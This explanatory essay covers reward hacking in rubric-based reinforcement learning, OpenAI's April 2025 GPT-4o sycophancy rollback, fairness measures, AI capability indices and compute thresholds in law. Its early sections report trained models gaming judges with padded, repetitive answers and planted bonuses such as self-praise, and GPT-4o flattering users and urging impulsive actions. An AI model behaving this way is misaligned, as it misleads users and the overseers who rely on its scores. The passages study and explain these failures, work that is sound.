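A rubric spells out what a reward model leaves implicit, which might make it harder to game. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so their figures probably understate how often the training judge gave credit wrongly.

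With the cheap judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, typically accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements or crediting a claim that the answer only hinted at. The cheap judge made about seven times as many, which is a strong argument for paying for a better one.

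A stronger judge does not make up for a poor rubric, however. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the medical prompts from the same model before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

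The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it might ramble or mislead. This resembles the theoretical result that a system sacrifices whatever its proxy omits. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the researchers ran each set-up once. The frontier models may also mark down long answers more than patients would, though all three models' judgments agreed on the direction of every change.

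Including a feature in the rubric may not protect it either. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a chat model's total rubric score kept rising while its score on the conciseness criteria steadily fell, because those criteria had too little weight to matter. The researchers then grouped the criteria into broad aspects, such as reliability and style, and gave each aspect equal influence. Late in training, the model averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 under the original scoring. Equal influence is also a value judgement, and in medicine factual reliability might reasonably count for much more than style.

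### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to find when training starts to do harm. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate prompts. The reference judge cost 20 times as much, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for scoring every answer in training.

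The training judge's score and the reference score both rose at first. In the medical run with the largest model (8 billion parameters), the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Their remedy is to drop randomly chosen criteria from the score at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as a neat summary at the top, then earns a reward only some of the time. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the largest model, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

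| Criteria removed | Medical peak (%) | Medical late (%) | Science peak (%) | Science late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout therefore reduced the decline but did not prevent it. A developer who trained on the full science rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a much better model (67.5%) than one who used dropout and kept training (57.4%), so dropout is most useful when a developer cannot tell when to stop.

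The smaller gains may be noise. The researchers ran nearly every set-up once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout, so dropout appeared to help in the first run but not in the second. The seven-point gain in science is harder to dismiss. Xia and colleagues also tested dropout separately and found improvements on all four of their benchmarks. Scores rose by about four points on GPQA Diamond, a science test with fixed answers, so a judge's bias cannot explain that gain. But the test has only 198 questions, so four points is about eight questions.

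Some rubrics repeat a requirement across several criteria, which makes random removal less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together. This raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, again within the range that a repeated run might produce.

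### What a falling reference score can establish

The reference judge may be biased too, so Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on how the two scores move rather than on the size of the gap between them. If the reference judge always marks 10 points too low and true quality rises from 50 to 55, the reference score still rises, from 40 to 45. A constant bias cannot turn a rise into a fall. So if one judge's score rises while the other's falls, at least one judge's error must be changing as the model changes. Training rewards the model for misleading the training judge but not the reference judge, so a growing error in the training judge is the more likely explanation.

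Alternatively, the reference judge's error may have grown. If training made answers longer, and the reference judge penalized length more than users do, it might underrate answers by 20 points instead of 10. Its score would then fall from 40 to 35 while true quality rose from 50 to 55. Yang and colleagues accept that the two curves cannot rule this out, so they also examined the answers. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. It is unlikely that these were good answers that the reference judge underrated. The study did not use human graders, who would have given more certainty.

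Comparing judges also does not reveal errors they share. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that scores from the training judge and the three frontier models rose together, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought training was going well. The problem appeared when the frontier models judged the answers without the rubric.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a flaw in the reward. One judge scored each answer normally. A second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers recorded the normal score separately, so they could see when the model began earning the bonus instead of improving its answers.

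The model exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was not associated with bad answers early in training. On medical prompts, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and exploitation of that bonus began at step 460. If this pattern holds more widely, the flaws that models exploit soonest will be rewards for features that seem reasonable. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8% to 36.1%, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%.

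The researchers then tested whether AI agents could find the exploitation from the training logs alone, without seeing the bonus. The best agent compared early and late answers and ran its own calculations. It detected all six cases, and its estimate of when the exploitation started was off by 20 steps on average, though in one run it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. This is encouraging, but every run in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A real judge also probably has several flaws at once.

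### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings are cheap to collect and come from the people a system is supposed to help, so they are an attractive addition to the training score. OpenAI added them for an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

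The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the combined score, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The ratings may still be useful information about what people enjoy, but at the higher weight they determine which answer the model learns to give.

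OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results from users and decided to launch. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

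The A/B test was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used to train the updated model. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will score well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers, who used a different kind of measure, noticed a problem.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret being flattered, but not if they go on enjoying it. In its later account, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users, and more attention to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results are good.

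All of this comes from OpenAI, which published no figures and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The account is good evidence that the checks missed a serious problem, but weaker evidence of how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Keeping some measures for checking only

These cases support the rule of using some measures only for checking, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also recommend. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests human judgements as one such measure. The school district could let the vendor train its tutor on the 40-signal index, while teachers interview a sample of pupils and keep the results out of the training data. The vendor could know all about the interviews, since a measure kept out of training need not be secret, although developers sometimes hide test questions to keep them out of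 training data.

The separate measure also has to be different enough to catch what the training score misses. Three more judges with the same rubric would not have revealed that the medical answers were getting worse overall. Someone also has to be willing to act on the result, and OpenAI was unwilling to do so when its testers were uneasy.

The rule requires paying for extra grading, and it may also lead to a worse model. The most accurate judge is the best one to check with, but a developer who holds it back for checking would often give up the best one to train with. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model scored 0.316 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, when trained with the stronger judge and at most 0.293 with the cheap one. Where the budget allows, it seems better to train with one strong judge and check with another from a different company, plus a small sample of human judgements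 made without the rubric.

A checking measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to select models. If a developer saves 30 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest reference score, that is a mild form of best-of-*n* selection, and the winning score will slightly overstate the model's quality. The effect is small for one model but can build up if the developer uses the same measure to choose between hundreds of designs. It is therefore worth keeping one measure that is used only for the final decision.

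Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that requires no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the frontier models' score. But in the medical run with the stronger judge, it kept improving until the end, even though the frontier models, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the answers from before training. A developer can use the signal to detect when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not to determine whether learning from it made the answers better.

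## Simple public measures compared with richer ones

A rubric that a patient can read in a minute will leave out much of what makes medical advice good. A longer rubric or a 40-signal index could capture more, but fewer people could follow it or check how someone had applied it. Political philosophers have argued about this trade-off for decades, because a government that wants to treat people fairly has to choose what to compare when judging who is worse off. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that the same dispute applies to efforts to make AI systems fair.

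### Resources and capabilities

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, such as income, wealth, rights, liberties and opportunities, which almost anyone would want whatever their plans in life. His difference principle allows economic inequality only if it benefits the worst-off group as much as possible. Applying it requires a measure that identifies this group and that citizens can check.

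Amartya Sen objected in a 1979 lecture that this approach measures the goods people have rather than what those goods do for them. Suppose two people each have £20,000 a year, but one uses a wheelchair and spends £6,000 of it on transport and equipment. The wheelchair user can do much less with the same income. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to do and be things they value, such as moving around freely or being well nourished. He thought the problem was widespread, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size.

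The best argument for capabilities is that money often can't solve the problem. We could keep the measure and pay the wheelchair user another £6,000, but a train ticket is useless to them if the station has no ramp. Elizabeth Anderson adds that segregation and stigma are relations between people, so transferring goods may not change them. She would ask whether people can function as equal citizens. Martha Nussbaum lists ten core capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and denies that any single number can represent them all.

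Defenders of resources as the measure, such as Thomas Pogge, reply that the difference principle requires a complete ranking of who is worse off and by how much. Measuring several capabilities doesn't produce one unless someone chooses how to weight them. Suppose Ann scores 0.9 for health and 0.4 for education, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, Ann is better off, by 0.65 to 0.60. If education counts twice as much as health, Ben is better off, by 0.63 to 0.57. Officials who set the weights can therefore decide who gets help, and Ann would find it hard to prove that they chose wrongly.

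Measuring capabilities also requires much more information. A tax office can look up someone's income, but a capability is something a person *could* do, which may leave no record. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person may be equally undernourished, although only the fasting person could eat. To tell such cases apart, officials would have to know about people's health, homes and families, which many people would reasonably not want to disclose. Pogge thinks a resource-based society can deal with disability through targeted welfare programmes, without rating how well each citizen functions.

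These are good reasons to want a simple measure, but primary goods also need weights, because they include things as different as rights, income and opportunities. Nussbaum argues that Rawls gets his clear ranking only by relying on income and wealth to identify the worst off, which leaves out other goods on his own list. Richard Arneson accepts that capabilities are harder to check, but argues that a society should accept a less public measure if it needs one to improve what people can do.

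### Lundgard's transfer to machine learning

Any principle of fair distribution contains a measure, which specifies what to distribute, and a rule, which specifies how to distribute it. Lundgard thinks fairness researchers in machine learning have often failed to separate the two, which makes it easy to take the measure for granted. He assesses measures by two criteria from the philosophical debate, sensitivity and publicity. A measure is sensitive if it responds to the differences between people and circumstances that affect their well-being, and public if people can understand and verify it.

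He argues that common fairness metrics, such as a model's accuracy or its error rates for different groups, satisfy publicity but not sensitivity. Like income, each is a single number that is easy to compare. But accuracy, like income, is usually only a means to something else. Someone can see that a model is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another without knowing whether accuracy benefits either group.

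One of his cases is phone software that suggests the next word. It tends to predict African-American English less accurately than standard American English because less of the training data is in that dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) treated accuracy as a resource and applied a version of the difference principle, training a model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst. If one model were 50% accurate for standard English and 30% for African-American English, and another were 45% and 40%, the second would be better under this rule.

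Lundgard objects to the measure, not the rule. Some speakers might be glad if their phones stopped marking their words as mistakes. Others use the dialect partly to resist the dominant culture, and might find a company's imitation of it insulting. Hashimoto and colleagues did test their models on people, but they used anonymous online workers who acted as speakers of one variety or the other, and didn't record the workers' backgrounds.

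This shows that nobody had validated the measure, but it doesn't show that greater accuracy was bad for anyone. The case is weaker than the health-cost algorithm, where researchers could identify the patients who lost out and estimate their number. The question would also be fairly easy to settle by asking people who speak the dialect.

Lundgard probably overstates how well accuracy figures meet the publicity criterion. They are easy to understand, but an outsider can't verify them without the model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group. Companies often release none of these. Journalists at ProPublica could compare the error rates of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, only after they obtained defendants' scores through a public-records request. Income meets the criterion better, largely because employers and tax offices keep records of it.

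### Choosing a measure with the people it affects

Lundgard suggests instead that the people a system affects should help choose the measure. They would agree on the relevant capabilities, then pick indicators for each one, which could be numbers, ratings or written testimony. Where it makes sense, they would convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the results, for example by averaging them. Developers would revise the system until everyone reached a minimum level, then raise that minimum. For the phone software, the capabilities might include enjoying a conversation and being able to change or reject the predictions.

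Averaging the scores could undo some of the benefit. Suppose the school district and its pupils choose three capabilities: solving problems alone, explaining a method, and using the tutor without assistance. A blind pupil whose screen reader doesn't work with the app might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which gives the same average as a pupil who scores 0.6 on all three. If the minimum acceptable average is 0.6, the district would conclude that it was serving both pupils adequately. Since 2010, the United Nations' Human Development Index has multiplied its health, education and income components instead of adding them, so that a high score on one makes up for less of a low score on another.

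The district may do better to set a minimum for each capability and not combine them. A parent could then check three plain figures, and nobody would have to choose weights. But the district might not be able to choose between two tutors from these figures if one were better at explaining and the other at solving problems.

Lundgard accepts that a participatory process may be slow and that people may never agree on a list. People may also place little value on things they have never been able to do, and a company could consult people without giving them any real power. He answers the objection about cost by noting that machine learning is a rich industry, which is a fair reply to a large AI company but not to a school district.

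He also suggests that a democratic process gives a measure a different kind of publicity. This seems right for the people who took part, who will know what they chose and why. But a parent who didn't take part would be no better able to recompute a child's score, and voting for a 40-signal index wouldn't make it easier to understand. Whether people are morally entitled to be able to check the measures that govern them is a separate question.

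### How much accuracy simplicity costs

The trade-off matters only if richer measures are better, and for some predictions they are barely better. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with much simpler models, using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right about 55% of the time.

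| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4 |
| Simple formula with 7 features | 66.6 |
| Simple formula with 2 features | 66.8 |
| More flexible model with 7 features | 65.2 |

The two features were the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Differences of a point or so are too small to show that the two-feature formula is better than COMPAS, but they are good evidence that COMPAS added little or nothing in this county.

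Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS used up to 137 features, which made their result look extraordinary. The company behind COMPAS replied that these came from a wider questionnaire and that only six affected the risk score. If so, the study compared two features with six, and its result is less surprising. The confusion also favours simple measures, because it arose when outside researchers could not see how the tool worked.

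*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method for building simple scoring rules. An analyst picks a few features that predict the outcome well, fits a weight to each, and then rounds the weights to small whole numbers. Jung and colleagues applied the method to decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Their rule gives each defendant points for youth and for previous failures to appear in court, and recommends release if the total is below a threshold. Defendants could calculate their own scores by hand and object if the court had miscounted.

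The rule was hard to evaluate because nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge detained would have come back to court. Jung and colleagues estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. The estimates could be wrong if judges had seen something important that wasn't in the records, so they also checked how much this might matter. They concluded that the simple rule did significantly better than the judges and about as well as a complex machine-learning model that used all the recorded features. Simple rules also did well on 22 datasets from other fields.

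These results don't answer Sen's objection, because a rule can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely for a small group. If 2% of defendants missed court because they were in hospital, a rule could misjudge every one of them and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. To find out whether a simple rule is sensitive enough, researchers therefore have to look at who it gets wrong.

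A richer measure clearly outperformed a simple one in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021), a study of knee pain. Doctors commonly grade arthritis from X-rays on a five-point scale. Black patients report more pain than white patients, and the grades accounted for only 9% of that gap. A neural network trained to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray image itself accounted for 43%. This suggests that less of the gap comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress, than the grades implied.

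This is strong evidence that the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard scale missed, and that this mattered more for Black patients. It is weaker evidence that the network should decide who gets surgery, because predicting pain is not the same as predicting who would benefit from an operation. The network is also much harder to inspect than a scale that a doctor can explain to a patient.

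The gain from a richer measure can come from more information or from a more complex formula. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues compared models that predict which patients will die in hospital. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5. At one hospital, a version of the short scores that doctors already use reached 0.85. With the full medical record, a regression reached 0.93 and deep learning reached 0.95.

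Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra information. That may not help a patient who wants to check the result, since a regression with thousands of inputs is also too large to follow. But it suggests that a complex model adds little when someone has already reduced each case to a few summary facts and the outcome is hard to predict, and much more when the input is an image or a long record and nobody knows which parts matter.

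### When equal weights are good enough

An index can also be simplified by giving every signal the same weight. This often works better than one would expect. Suppose two signals are on the same scale, the best weights for predicting an outcome are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the correlation between the signals is *ρ*. The correlation between the best index and an equally weighted one is

(*w*₁ + *w*₂)√(1 + *ρ*) / √(2(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*ρw*₁*w*₂)).

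Suppose the best weights are 3 and 1, so equal weights are badly wrong, and the best index has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome.

| Correlation between the signals | Correlation between the two indices | Equal-weight index's correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

If the signals tend to rise together, weighting them equally loses almost nothing, because someone who scores well on one usually scores well on the other.

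In practice nobody knows the best weights, and estimating them from a small sample can introduce larger errors than weighting every measure equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected examples in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). One study used three facts from the applications of 111 graduate students to predict how university staff would later rate them. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, while fitted weights gave 0.38 on new data. Another study predicted the psychiatric diagnoses of 861 patients from 11 test scores. There, fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.46 and equal weights 0.34, presumably because the larger sample made the fitted weights more reliable.

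Equal weights are therefore a sensible choice when data is scarce, the signals are positively correlated, and the designer knows whether each signal is good or bad. They are a poor choice if one signal matters far more than the rest, or if someone has padded the index with signals that don't matter.

Equal weights also become riskier when someone optimises the index. In the earlier example with a true value of 3*x* + *y*, equal weights put the worse option first because it had more *y* and less *x*. Such conflicts may be rare among existing tutors, but a vendor whose bonus depends on *x* + *y* has a reason to create one by giving up some *x* to gain a larger amount of *y*. The positive correlation that made equal weights harmless would then weaken or disappear. A district could reasonably use equal weights to compare tutors already on sale, but should be more careful about paying a vendor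 according to the result.

### A time horizon for AI models

People who want to track how capable AI systems are becoming also have to choose between a readable number and a richer index. The best-known readable number is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve such as

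probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Early in 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Almost anyone can understand "50 minutes", but the number depends on several choices, including the success rate. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long, or around 10 minutes. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, *β* is about 0.86 and the horizon at 95% success is under two minutes. A company that needs reliable work and a researcher who can discard failed attempts should look at very different figures for the same model.

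The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set and added more long tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This change in the test raised estimated annual growth from roughly tenfold to seventeenfold. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Soon afterwards, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was close to the top of the test, where few tasks were left to distinguish it from a better one.

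METR responded with longer and more varied tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of these useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

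These results don't contradict each other. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, while most months-long projects require people to work together. Someone who saw only "27 hours" would probably expect a model to manage any 27-hour job about half the time.

Human completion time is also an uneven scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period when time horizons doubled quickly could therefore partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty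 barely rises.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. These results are more reassuring for someone who wants to know how fast models are improving than for a manager deciding how long a task to give one.

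Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that the horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from his method, because he inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on another index instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible. These problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, though, and the gap is consistent with METR's finding that models did much worse on messier tasks.

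A public task list also helps anyone who wants to raise the score. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier version of the test had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that METR had published descriptions of the tasks they came from. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar contests.

### A statistical index of AI capability

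The basic idea behind Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, its combined benchmark score, is that each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A benchmark has the most influence on a model's position when its slope is steep and its difficulty is close to the model's level, because small differences in capability then produce large differences in the score. If every good model scores 99% on a benchmark, that benchmark has little effect on their positions.

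People still have to decide which benchmarks to include in an index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 on maths benchmarks alone, a record, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. An index with more software benchmarks might have put Fable 5.1 first overall, and a company looking for a coding agent should probably ignore the overall ranking.

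A lead of two points is also within the range of ordinary revisions. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the same model, Fable 5.1, at 166. New benchmark results or a new method can change a score. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) recommends this approach because it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Larger gaps are more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

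Fitting the weights statistically can't repair a bad benchmark. Mantell and Stewart also report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

The two measures support each other to some extent. *METR Time Horizons* compares them and finds that the rate of progress on both roughly doubled from early 2024. But both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so even if they agree, both could overstate progress on work that requires judgement.

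The time horizon is much easier to understand than the index, since a score of 166 means nothing without other models' scores to compare it with. It is not obviously easier to verify. METR publishes a lot of data, and outsiders have used it to reanalyse the results. But ErnestScribbler had to ask for more data to test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could have distorted the trend. Most readers have to take either number on trust, though the organisations that produce them let experts check much of their work.

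METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a far richer assessment, based on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is closer to what policymakers want to know than a score on software tasks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose where its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they can't check, but METR warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

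## Training compute as a legal proxy for AI risk

METR and Epoch AI can score a model only once it exists, but a regulator who wants safeguards in place before release has to decide earlier which models deserve attention. Nobody can measure the risk of a model that hasn't been trained yet. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have therefore relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as a multiplication.

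*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the appeal of training compute as a legal proxy for AI risk. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so they can estimate the compute before training starts. An inspector can roughly check the figure without seeing the model's design. Large runs are expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

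The main reason to use training compute as a proxy for risk is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Among 231 language models, those with larger training runs were generally better at predicting the next word. Compute also helps predict average performance across many tasks, but it is an unreliable predictor for any single task, which is a problem for a regulator worried about one ability, such as hacking. Capability is itself only a proxy for risk, and Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between the two is poorly understood.

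### Counting the operations

A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

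6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. By the simple formula, training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that much compute. The smaller model is below the threshold and would cross it only if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation for Llama, which accounts for the long texts in its training data, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple formula is off by only about 6%.

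Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

An inspector who knows the hardware can make a separate estimate:

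training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved.

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they averaged 40% of that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days. Developers typically achieve between 20% and 60%, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the 67 days would estimate the training compute at 1.9 to 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is imprecise, but the whole range is above the European threshold.

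Close cases are harder. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates, and would use the geometric mean. For estimates of 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, this is

√(0.8 × 1.4) × 10²⁵ = 1.06 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the threshold, although one of the two methods put the model below it.

The total also depends on what counts as training. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly helps adjust the final model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments. They would exclude compute used to generate reusable training data with another model, although a recital in the EU law lists generating such data among the activities that improve a model. For a mixture of experts built from ten existing models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, they would count 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. They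 accept that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but see no evidence yet that the practice would become common.

### Two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

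A general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk because of its training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

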